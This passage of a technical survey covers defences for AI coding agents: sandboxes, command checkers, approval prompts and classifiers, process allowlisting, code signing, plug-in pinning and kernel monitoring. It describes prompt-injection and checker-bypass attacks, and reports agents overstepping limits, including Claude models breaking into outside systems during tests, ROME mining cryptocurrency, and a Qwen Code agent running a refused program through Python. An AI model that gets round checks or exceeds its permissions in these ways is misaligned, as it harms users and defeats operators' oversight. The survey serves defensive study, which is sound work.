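A smaller test in September supports the case for layers. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports trying six kinds of attack on four sandboxes (nono, Claude Code's own sandbox and two that TNG had developed). None blocked every attack, but all did better than no sandbox. The test project contained a file full of access keys. Such keys are hard to protect because an agent normally needs to read the project, and a file-access rule that allows this also exposes any keys stored there.

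### How sandboxes fail

A misconfigured sandbox can fail even if its software has no flaws. In *Autonomous AI Agents*, Williams examined smolagents, a framework that runs Python code written by a model. By default, the code can load only 11 basic modules. A widely used course showed developers how to add common data-analysis libraries, which can also read and write files. In Williams's tests, a model with these libraries was sometimes able to read and overwrite files on the machine. Williams recommends keeping the default list, writing a narrow tool for each additional task, and running the code in a container or on a remote service. The credential folder in Unit 42's experiment was exposed by a similar mistake in setting up a container.

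In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected a supposedly simulated environment to the internet. A simple way to detect this kind of error is to try connecting to a forbidden address before each run.

Flaws in the kernel or the sandbox software also cause escapes. The main remedies are updating promptly and adding a second barrier that doesn't depend on the same code. A microVM gives limited protection if nobody updates it, and updates can be slow to reach users even after the developers of the underlying software have fixed a flaw. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the self-hosted version of E2B had kept the same version of its microVM software for 399 days, and Arrakis for more than 15 months.

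A program can also do harm without breaking out of the sandbox, by leaving a file that trusted software outside later reads and acts on with the user's full rights. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, reported in July that Pillar Security had found leading coding agents open to such escapes. A stronger kernel barrier wouldn't help, because the file crosses the boundary through a folder that the user deliberately shared.

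The usual remedy is to make certain files in the shared folder read-only. The code editor Zed doesn't let its agent write to the folder where Git keeps its records, even with the user's permission, because commands stored there would run outside the sandbox. Codex protects the same folder and its own settings. Claude Code and Cursor protect more files, including editor settings.

Such lists can't cover every file, since the agent needs to change the project's own code. If planted text leads the agent to write harmful code there, as in AIShellJack, the sandbox won't restrict that code when a developer runs the program outside it. It is safer to run the project's programs inside the sandbox too, or to give the agent a copy of the project and bring back only the changes that someone has reviewed.

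### A computation that stays inside

A well-configured sandbox would stop the helper in the running example from reading the user's private files or changing other projects, but the helper could still run its long computation on the operator's processors without escaping. ROME, too, was running its code in a sandbox when it began mining.

Restricting outbound network traffic can remove an outside attacker's reason for running unauthorised code. In Codex's default sandbox, a cryptocurrency miner couldn't contact its pool, so it would earn nothing, though it would still slow down the machine. But blocking the network wouldn't stop a user who wrote the code to get free computing from a hosted service, because the result can come back in the agent's ordinary output.

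Trend Micro's study of ChatGPT's hosted interpreter found that the container had no internet access, but it found no restriction on starting background services. In a demonstration, a single planted instruction led the agent to start a service that watched for documents and replaced the links in them. The service could run until the session ended, which might take several hours. The user could download the altered documents and share them, spreading the harm outside the sandbox even though the service never escaped it.

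The demonstration only altered documents, but a heavy calculation could also keep running after the agent had answered, although OpenAI may have changed the interpreter since 2024. Trend Micro recommends disabling background processes or restricting them to specific operations, and limiting memory, processor use and running time.

Some sandboxes already set part of such a limit. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, an E2B microVM had about half a gigabyte of memory on a host with 64 gigabytes, so a program inside couldn't take the rest. The program could still compute for as long as the microVM kept running, unless the operator had also set a quota. With WebAssembly in a browser, the user's computer does the work instead of the provider's. That removes the incentive for a customer seeking free computing, but a helper written by a stranger would still use the user's computing power.

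## Command allowlists and human approval

A sandbox limits what a command can do while it runs. Before that, the harness decides whether to run it, usually by checking the command's text against a list of rules or by asking the user.

### How the check works

A model can propose several commands on one line, so the harness first splits the line into separate commands and their arguments. It then checks each command against an allowlist of commands that may run without the user's approval and a denylist of commands that may not run. The harness runs the line if every command matches the allowlist and refuses if any command matches the denylist. Otherwise, it asks the user or refuses, depending on the settings.

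Allowlist rules match the text of a command, but the user cares about its effects. In the running example, a rule allowing Python scripts would let the helper run, and so would a narrower rule naming the exact script.

Many users write much broader rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Rules allowing any shell command accounted for 5%, and rules allowing any program in a language such as Python accounted for another 43%. Anthropic considers the two kinds practically equivalent, since a Python program can run any command.

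### What the checker approves and what the shell runs

A rule can fail even when the text of a command fully determines what it will do. The harness interprets the text to check it, and the shell, the program that carries out typed commands, may interpret it differently. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counted 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass agents' command checks. OpenClaw accounted for 113 of them, and ten other products accounted for the other 58.

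ParseGap tests for such mismatches by giving each command to an agent's unmodified checker and separately running it in Bash, a common shell, inside an isolated container. ParseGap records which programs start and which files change, and counts a violation if the checker allows a command whose effects break a fixed policy. Li tested eight agents this way, using six sets of attacks with 4,174 cases that had a forbidden effect.

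Li traced the violations to 17 causes, two of which were permissive default settings rather than defects. Some checkers split a line differently from Bash and so missed a second command. Every checker also approved some file-inspection utilities that can write files or start other programs when given certain arguments. In one agent, matching an allow rule turned off the user's configured sandbox, which had prevented every forbidden change when Li tested it alone.

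The table shows how the checkers handled three groups of commands under a policy that permitted only reading. The first group contains attacks that use approved utilities, and the other two contain ordinary commands.

| Agent | Attacks allowed (of 55) | Ordinary commands wrongly allowed (of 316) | Harmless commands held back (of 161) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 20 | 2 | 28 |
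| Codex | 39 | 2 | 37 |
| Roo Code | 41 | 12 | 4 |
| Gemini CLI | 41 | 39 | 6 |
| OpenCode | 41 | 48 | 4 |
| Cline | 44 | 219 | 0 |
| Qwen Code | 47 | 53 | 3 |

Cline's figures for ordinary commands come from a looser setting than the others'. Codex wrongly allowed only two ordinary commands but most of the attacks, so good results in everyday use are weak evidence of how a checker will handle an attacker. Codex also held back 23% of the harmless commands, each of which could trigger another prompt for the user.

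Li then had two models run such commands in the complete products. Where the user had set restrictions, the forbidden effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 of 33 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which sometimes made no shell call. Li asked for the command directly in these trials, so they confirm that the flaws can be exploited in practice but don't measure how often an attacker would succeed. In a smaller test of two agents, Li planted the request in a project's introductory document. The effect occurred in all nine trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and three of nine with DeepSeek.

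Li notified the vendors on 22 November 2026 and is withholding the exact triggers during a 90-day disclosure period while they prepare fixes. The paper records no replies from the vendors. The developers of Roo Code and Continue had already archived their projects, so people who still use those two agents may never get a fix.

Li built an alternative, ShellPlan, which interprets a command once, checks the resulting plan and executes that plan without a shell. It also limits the arguments each utility may take. ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 attack cases. In a separate test with ten models, none of 90 attack runs succeeded with ShellPlan, while 62 succeeded without a check. The models completed 74 of 100 ordinary tasks with ShellPlan and 93 without it, and the four smaller models accounted for most of the difference.

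ShellPlan rejected all 108 read-only steps in one collection of real agent sessions because each command began by changing directories, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Its guarantees also exclude commands that run a project's own code, such as its tests. It therefore stops a command from being interpreted in two different ways, but doesn't solve the helper file problem.

### What built-in controls prevent, and what they cost

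A check that blocks attacks may also stop the agent from finishing its work. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in six harnesses, all using the model GLM-5.2. Each of its 23 programming tasks included misleading instructions or malicious resources, but also had a legitimate way to complete it. The researchers ran the tasks with one security control on or off, for 2,500 trials in total. Separate automatic checks recorded whether parts of the work were complete and whether particular harmful effects had occurred.

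The table gives the percentage of those checks that found an attack's effect or a completed piece of work. It includes only harnesses that could run both with the control on and with it off.

| Control | Attack effects, off | Attack effects, on | Completed work, off | Completed work, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |
| Command allowlist | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
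| Command denylist | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Limits on MCP tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Prompt-injection filter (one harness) | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

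Network isolation and read-only mode nearly eliminated the attacks but prevented a lot of legitimate work, because some tasks needed the network or had to change files. The loss in the project-trust row comes entirely from Gemini CLI, which would not start in an untrusted project. The denylist improved the completed work, partly because it blocked some attacks that had spoilt the agent's output by copying a signing key into it.

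Each control was tested on its own tasks, usually only two, so the rows can't be used to rank the controls. The denylist, for example, was tested against attacks that used recognisably dangerous operations. ParseGap's results suggest the denylist would do worse against an attacker who looked for a way around it.

In the first row, "on" means that the harness skipped its approval requests, as in AIShellJack's tests. When automatic approval was off, a second model answered those requests, so the row compares no review with review by a model. It doesn't measure how well people review commands.

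The allowlist reduced the rate of attack effects from 93.3% to 18.3% in Qwen Code, but only from 100% to 95% in gptme. In one Qwen Code run, planted instructions presented an unauthorised checking program as a necessary step. The harness refused to run the program directly, so the agent ran it through the Python interpreter, which the allowlist permitted. In another run, the agent completed the same task without the program.

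### Separate permissions for each sub-agent

A policy for a whole task has to permit everything the task requires. If the agent divides the work among sub-agents, every sub-agent gets permissions that only one of them may need. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) addresses this with CapScope, which gives each sub-agent its own set of permissions.

Before the agent reads any file contents, a separate model call uses the user's request and the names of the project's files to predict which permissions the task will need. Fixed code turns this prediction into a limit on permissions, which text the agent reads later cannot raise. When the main agent delegates part of the work, the harness grants only the requested permissions that are within this limit.

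Each permission, or capability, is a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is a type of effect (reading, writing or running a command) and *φ* is a rule that accepts or rejects the details of a tool call, such as its file path. The harness carries out a call only if the agent making it holds a capability with the right *e* whose *φ* accepts those details. A sub-agent can receive (*e*, *φ′*) only if the ceiling contains some (*e*, *φ*) whose *φ* accepts everything *φ′* accepts, so delegation can narrow permissions but never widen them.

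Suppose one sub-agent runs a project's tests and another repairs the code. The test output contains a planted instruction to replace a signing key in a source file. The first sub-agent may try to obey, but the harness blocks the change because that sub-agent has no write permission. The second sub-agent can still edit files to repair the code.

Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three simpler arrangements on five small Python repairs. They planted instructions in five kinds of places and ran each combination three times, for 300 runs.

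| Permissions | Attacks that succeeded (of 75) | Repairs completed (of 75) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| The same policy for every task | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for each task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The policy used for every task blocked familiar dangers, such as access to key files, but the planted requests looked like ordinary project work. Under CapScope, the model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 runs, so the improvement came mainly from the harness rather than a more cautious model. All three successful attacks used an instruction file that the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that planted text can still influence which permissions the main agent requests for a sub-agent.

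Agents took more than twice as long with CapScope as with no restrictions, partly because they often retried blocked actions. Two of CapScope's seven failed repairs failed because the permission ceiling left out a permission the agent needed. Such omissions may be more common in larger projects, where it is harder to tell from file names what a task will involve. The experiment used only one model, Qwen3.5-Flash.

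Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that an allowed test command can run untrusted code from the project, so CapScope would not stop the helper either.

### How people handle approval prompts

When no rule determines whether a command may run, the harness may ask the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

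Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so developers might be more careful on their own machines.

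Developers also report fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Interviewees said there were too many requests to check individually, and one complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". They also said the interruptions cancelled out the time the agent saved.

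In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This extra care helps against obvious dangers, but less against attacks such as the 0DIN demonstration, where the harmful step looked like routine setup.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its actions carefully before approving them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to often approve actions this way than those who did not (70% versus 43%).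 Heavier use of agents did not explain this gap, but the survey cannot show what caused it.

Reducing the number of approval prompts may not be enough to improve decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that sometimes exceeded its instructions. Some reviewed every action themselves, some relied on a model's review, and some first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that wrote them blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for those who reviewed every action and 54% for those who relied on the model.

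The participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions until later. Under the rules, 148 unwanted actions went ahead, and a person had approved 133 of them. Individual approval worked much better here than in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps because these participants saw only 18 prompts, about everyday actions they could understand.

### Approval by a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier model. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review, while the classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands. Auto mode also ignores rules that allow any Python program to run, since they would let commands bypass the classifier.

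The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter flags actions that might be dangerous, and a slower stage reasons about them. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps text planted in a file from reaching the classifier directly. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user.

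In Anthropic's original tests, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. In most of the missed real cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

A later version of the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) from the experiment with paid testers, far more than the testers refused. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943. But every command in this comparison was dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Judging the classifier also requires its false-alarm rate, which Anthropic does not give for this version.

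Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks. The effect of automatic review is clearer in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% when a model reviewed its actions.

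The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published attacks designed to get past auto mode with Opus 5. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that these attacks worked in three of five runs in two set-ups and four of five in another. The samples are too small for a reliable rate, but they show that the zero success rate in Anthropic's test does not apply to every attack.

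Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends using the mode in an isolated environment, and the company still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves. In the running example, the classifier would receive the user's request to test the script and a command that does so, but not the helper's contents, even if the agent had read the file, because the classifier doesn't see tool results. The AI Now researchers' attack got past automatic approval similarly, using a program that appeared to be part of the review the user had requested. Once the harness has approved such a command, only a control outside the harness, such as the operating system's rules on which programs may start, can stop what the command launches.

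## Process allowlisting and code signing

Process allowlisting is an operating-system rule that only approved programs may start. A harness checks the text of a command, but the operating system can check every program the command launches.

### How the operating system decides

A program needs the kernel's help to start another program, just as it does to open a file. With allowlisting on, the operating system first identifies the program's file and compares it with a policy, a set of rules written by an administrator. It then starts the program or blocks it. In the running example, the operating system checks Python when the script starts, and checks any other program that the helper file tries to start. The user's request and the model's reasons don't affect the result.

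NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (October 2015; "whitelisting" is an older term for allowlisting) contrasts the method with antivirus software, which permits any file not known to be bad. An allowlist permits only files known to be good, so it can stop a malicious program that nobody has seen before. The screening methods described earlier often fail to stop such programs.

Windows has a built-in allowlisting tool called App Control for Business, formerly Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC). According to Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*, Windows first applies the rules that block files, then those that allow them. If no rule matches, the policy may still allow a program that came from an approved installer or has a good reputation in Microsoft's records. Otherwise, Windows blocks it. By default, a policy covers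 only code that runs inside the kernel, so administrators must turn on another option to control ordinary programs. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode, in which Windows lets every program run but logs those the policy would have blocked.

### Location, signature and hash

A policy can identify a program by its location on disk, its publisher's signature or its cryptographic hash. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different value.

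| Rule based on | What it lets through | What an update to the program requires |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Any file in the approved folder | Nothing |
| Publisher's signature | Any program that the publisher has signed | Nothing, unless the publisher changes its key |
| Hash | Only that exact file | A new entry for each version |

A rule that allows programs by their location is only as strong as the limits on who can write to that location. Windows therefore checks by default that only administrators can write there. This gives little protection on a laptop whose owner works as an administrator, because an agent running under the owner's account may also have write access. Broad rules can also match files that their author never considered. In Microsoft's example, a rule for a file-compression program would also match a file in a "Malware" folder within a user's downloads.

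A signature rule needs less upkeep than a list of hashes, but NIST warns that it also allows older versions of the publisher's software, including those with known vulnerabilities. Windows can limit this by requiring a minimum version number. NIST says that combining signatures and hashes is generally the most accurate method, though it can be hard to maintain.

Administrators can reduce that burden by naming trusted updaters, programs that have the files they install added to the allowlist automatically. This would be dangerous if the trusted updater were an agent's package manager, because a malicious package from PyPI would be allowlisted too. Microsoft offers a safer version for companies that distribute software through its management service, Intune. Windows tags those programs as coming from a known source, and the company has chosen each one beforehand.

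macOS and Linux can use the same three kinds of evidence, but their usual defaults are less strict than an allowlist. When a user first opens a downloaded application, macOS checks that an identified developer has signed it and that Apple has scanned it for malware. This check depends on a marker that web browsers attach to downloads and many command-line tools do not, so a program that an agent downloads may escape it. Most Linux systems will start any program file that the account has permission to run. Administrators can add fapolicyd, a service that normally trusts the files that the system's own package manager installed and can block others.

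### An approved interpreter can run any script

If the helper file in the running example contains or downloads a compiled mining program, the operating system blocks that program because it isn't on the list, even though the user asked for the script and the harness allowed it. If the helper's author writes the same computation in Python, the operating system may let it run. It receives only a request to start Python, an approved program with the expected signature and hash, and treats the script as data for Python to read.

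Microsoft acknowledges in *Script enforcement with App Control for Business* that App Control does not control scripts run by interpreters that never check its policy, and says that many Python and Java engines don't check it. An administrator who allows such an interpreter implicitly allows every script it can run.

Rewriting a miner as a script would slow it down, because Python is slow at this kind of work. But a script can use compiled libraries that the administrator has already approved. For example, a helper that trained a model for a stranger could run at full speed by using the machine-learning library already installed for the user's own work.

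Allowlisting would have affected some of the attacks described earlier much more than others. The poisoned Ultralytics releases downloaded a separate mining program, which a strict policy would have blocked. The AI Now researchers' attack also depended on an unknown compiled program. In the 0DIN demonstration, however, a script passed text from a DNS record to the shell, which developers need and would normally approve. Most of AIShellJack's payloads could also have used ordinary system commands to look for passwords and keys. These are inferences from how the attacks worked, because NIST's guide predates coding agents and Microsoft's documentation describes the rules without measuring how well they stop attacks.

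Allowlisting is also harder when an agent writes software, because each build has a new hash and no publisher's signature. The administrator could approve everything in the project's build folder, but a malicious script could put its own program there. Signing every build automatically would also give a valid signature to any malicious code in the project. The remaining option, approving each build by hand, would bring back the interruptions that led users to stop reading permission prompts.

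NIST finds allowlisting more practical on centrally managed machines that do the same work every day. A developer's laptop is nearly the opposite, but a server that only passes requests to AI models fits well. Attackers installed miners on exposed LiteLLM servers, which had this kind of fixed job. An allowlist could have blocked an unfamiliar mining program there without interrupting much legitimate work.

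### Script enforcement, fixed images and agent accounts

Script enforcement extends the policy from programs to the scripts they run. It depends on the interpreter, which must check whether the policy allows a file before running it, and then act on the result. Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell* describes this process for PowerShell, a Windows shell. Recent versions can run an approved script normally, refuse a forbidden one, or run an unapproved one in a restricted mode that prevents it from loading arbitrary outside code. Commands that a user types also run in the restricted mode.

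The restrictions limit which functions a script can use but not how long it runs, so a long calculation in plain PowerShell could still occupy the processor. The logs can also mislead an investigator, because Windows records an unapproved script as "blocked" even when the interpreter runs it with restrictions.

Some security products try to cover Python, but they may not keep up with new versions. Arctic Wolf's *Device policy* describes a setting that controls scripts for Python 2.7 and 3.0 to 3.8, versions that Python's developers no longer support. On Linux, fapolicyd can make a decision when a program opens a file, so it can refuse an unlisted Python script. But an agent can also pass code to Python as text without saving it in a file, and a rule about files doesn't cover that.

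Script enforcement also takes upkeep. Microsoft tells administrators to add rules for the scripts in its own security product, Defender for Endpoint, because some features don't work properly without those rules. A coding agent constantly writes new scripts, so it could do little unsupervised if each one needed approval.

Another partial defence is to give the agent a fixed image, a prepared copy of a system that contains only the tools its job requires. The operator makes the program folders read-only and blocks programs from being started from any folder the agent can write to. This suits a hosted data-analysis service, whose users need Python and a known set of libraries but rarely need to install compiled programs. The operator can also leave out unnecessary interpreters. Microsoft recommends blocking PowerShell and the build tool MSBuild, among others, unless a business needs them, because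 attackers can use them to get around App Control. This advice is easier to follow for a data-analysis agent than for one that builds Windows software. Python has to stay in either case, so the script version of the helper would still run.

An administrator can also give an agent its own user account and apply stricter rules to that account than to the human user's. AppLocker, an older Windows tool, lets administrators assign a rule to one user or group, according to Microsoft. An administrator could then block the agent from starting programs that the human user can still run. But Microsoft now gives AppLocker only security fixes and prefers App Control, whose policies have traditionally applied to a whole device.

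Microsoft's newer work on agents relies more on isolation. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes Microsoft Execution Containers, which can run an agent in a session with its own account and attribute everything the session does to that account. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot has adopted a lighter form that restricts which files and network addresses agent-generated code can access. This avoids having to approve each new script, but it has the same limits as other sandboxes.

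### What a signature proves

Signature rules depend on code signing. A publisher first creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and makes the other public. A certificate authority, an organisation that operating systems trust to check identities, then issues a certificate connecting the public key to the publisher's name. To sign a file *m*, the publisher computes its hash, *H*(*m*), and uses the private key to produce a signature:

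*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*)).

The user's computer computes the hash of the file it has received, *m′*, and runs a second calculation:

Verify(public key, *H*(*m′*), *s*).

Verification succeeds only if the received file matches the signed one and the signature came from the corresponding private key. The computer must also check that the certificate leads back to an authority it trusts and that the authority hasn't revoked it.

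A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the publisher's private key signed exactly this file, but the file may still be harmful. The publisher may be malicious, a thief may have the key, or an attacker may have altered the code before the publisher signed it. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, recounts an intrusion in which an attacker hijacked a coding assistant's session and later poisoned a package in the victim company's own section of a registry. If the company's build system had signed that package automatically, the poisoned package would have had a valid signature.

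Signing the agent leaves the same gap. Microsoft (2025) announced that agents on Windows would need a signature from a trusted source, and that Windows could block an agent whose signature had been revoked. This could help remove a malicious agent, but the signature covers the agent's own program, not the scripts it writes or the helper file a user gives it.

### Signed packages, skills and build records

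The same limits apply to signed packages and skills. A skill's signature can cover its written instructions as well as its scripts, so an agent could detect changes to either after signing. But the agent couldn't use the signature to determine whether the instructions were safe to follow. In the skills.sh campaign, attackers published harmless skills and later added instructions to steal credentials. They could have signed both versions with the same key, and both signatures would have been valid.

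NIST mentions a scheme in which the publisher signs a program to show where it came from, and the organisation using the program adds a second signature to record its approval. If this were applied to skills, an agent would load only those its operator had reviewed and signed. A later malicious version would lack the operator's signature, though the reviewer could still miss a payload in the first version.

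Publishers of free software often have no certificate and no safe place to keep a private key for years. Sigstore, an open-source project, replaces the permanent key with one that lasts only minutes. The publisher logs in through an existing account, or a build system identifies itself, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that identity. It also enters the signature in a public log, where publishers can look for signatures they didn't make.

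SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for build records. Each record names the source code and the build system that produced a file, and the build system signs the record. A user can then check that a package came from the project's public code through its usual build process.

In the Ultralytics attack, a package manager that required a matching build record could have rejected the releases that the attackers published with a stolen token. But the project's real build system could have issued authentic records for the releases made through the compromised build process, because it had built those malicious packages itself.

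### Pinned versions

Pinning a package makes the installer use one particular version instead of the newest. Projects pinned to earlier versions of LiteLLM or Ultralytics would not have installed the malicious releases. A pin can specify a version number or a hash. A hash is stronger because the installer can check the file it receives against it, whereas with only a version number the installer relies on the registry to supply the right file.

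Pinning a version also blocks security fixes, so someone has to review new versions and update the pin. Each update risks approving a malicious release.

### Plugin4Shell

Pins also protect plug-ins for coding agents. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) introduced a common format for packaging skills and MCP servers as a plug-in for agents from different companies. In November, GitHub let administrators require that Copilot's skills, hooks and MCP servers come only from plug-ins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. This gives a company one place to control what its agents load, but makes it more important that the installed plug-in is the one someone reviewed.

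Agents usually find plug-ins through a marketplace, a catalogue that lists the repository for each one. The repository's owner can change the code after a review. *Plugin4Shell*, by the security company AIR, mentions the hijacking of 925 existing skills through their repositories. A marketplace can guard against such changes by pinning a plug-in to the hash of the reviewed commit, or saved version.

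On 17 September 2026, AIR researchers Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not properly enforce these pins. Each agent requested the pinned commit but didn't check what it received. Someone who controlled the plug-in's repository could give a different version the pinned hash as its name. Git then chose that version over the commit the hash identified. The agent installed the attacker's code but reported installing the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a similar flaw involving a different name.

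The agents used the hash only to request code and didn't check that the code they received matched it, so the attack didn't need to break the hash function. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix that identifies the installed commit and stops if it doesn't match the pin.

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. The table shows the situation on 27 September, when Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages.

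| Agent | Fixed version | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Released on 16 June, with no mention of the fix in its release notes |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | Listed in the release notes, and AIR confirmed the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | GitHub's documentation described pinned plug-ins as immune to later changes in the repository |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product for most users |

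AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything once the plug-in is installed. Trent explains that Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plug-in with a malicious one.

The attack required narrower conditions than AIR's headline, "millions of agents affected", suggests. The victim had to have a plug-in whose repository the attacker controlled, perhaps through a stolen account. AIR notes that a marketplace could block the main form of the attack by accepting only hosts that reject hash-like names, which in practice means GitHub. Plug-ins hosted on GitHub were therefore apparently safe from this form, which affected every agent except Gemini CLI. AIR also has a commercial interest, since it sells a marketplace and a filter that it says were not affected.

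Even so, AIR is right that a marketplace couldn't fully fix the flaw, because the agent fetches the code and only the agent can check what reached the user's machine. For users without a fixed version, Digital Matters recommends controlling who can add plug-in sources and finding out which repositories the pins point to.

Even a correctly enforced pin keeps any payload that the reviewer missed. It also covers only the files in the pinned commit, not any code that the plug-in downloads when it runs.

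## Process monitoring, resource limits and kill switches

If a payload gets past every check and starts to run, the operator can still detect it, limit the resources it uses and stop it. The operator can't rely on the agent's own report alone to detect it. In the running example, the helper's computation is missing from that report.

### What a monitor outside the agent can record

The operating system handles every process start, file opening and network connection, so a monitor can get its information from the operating system instead of the agent. For each new process, the monitor can record the program, arguments, time, user account and parent process. In the example, the parent links lead from the computation back through Python and the shell to the harness. The harness's log shows which tool call it was running at that time, so an investigator can match the two records and trace the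 computation to the command that tested the script.

The monitor has to record each process as it starts. If a script ends while a background process it started is still running, the operating system gives that process a new parent, and a later list of running processes won't show which script started it. On Linux, the operator can avoid this by starting each tool call in its own control group, which keeps a process and all its descendants together.

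System calls show which files a process opens and which addresses it contacts, but they reveal little about a long calculation, which makes almost no system calls. A program can also give the GPU a large amount of work in a few requests. The monitor must therefore also regularly measure each process's processor, memory and GPU use.

A monitor on the host can see the processes in a container but not those inside a microVM. The operator would need a second monitor inside the microVM, and a program that took over the microVM's kernel could tamper with that monitor. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which tracks agents' processes and files, assumes that the kernel is trustworthy and that the attacker has not gained kernel privileges. That assumption is much less safe when the agent runs with administrator rights.

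### Tracing an action to a model's response

Several recent monitors use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. Before running a program, the kernel checks that it will finish and will use memory safely. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF to record system calls and to read messages between the agent and its model before they are encrypted or after they are decrypted. An investigator can then compare the actions requested in the model's output with what the machine did. The logs may contain private prompts and access keys, so the operator has to protect them.

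AgentSight connects the two records through process ancestry, timing and similar text. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a delay can break this connection. Suppose an attacker gets an agent to write a script and schedule it to run every hour. The system's scheduler later starts the script, so the new process isn't a descendant of the agent, which may have stopped hours before.

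AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model and attaches the label to the files the agent writes. When the scheduler runs one of those files, the label passes to the new process and its network connections. In two case studies, AgentLoupe traced a scheduled script to the exchange that produced it, and traced a command in one session to an instruction file altered in an earlier session.

AgentLoupe made Claude Code's tasks take 4.5% to 8.0% longer, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight. Two case studies are too few to estimate a detection rate, and Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often labels spread too far or get lost. They argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss the attacks in both case studies, but they didn't test this.

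### What the transcript leaves out

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured how much system calls help detect attacks when added to an agent's transcript. They recorded 4,047 sessions of an agent working in containers, covering 17 kinds of attack and harmless work. They then tested how well ten detectors identified the malicious sessions from the system calls, from the transcript and tool descriptions, or from both.

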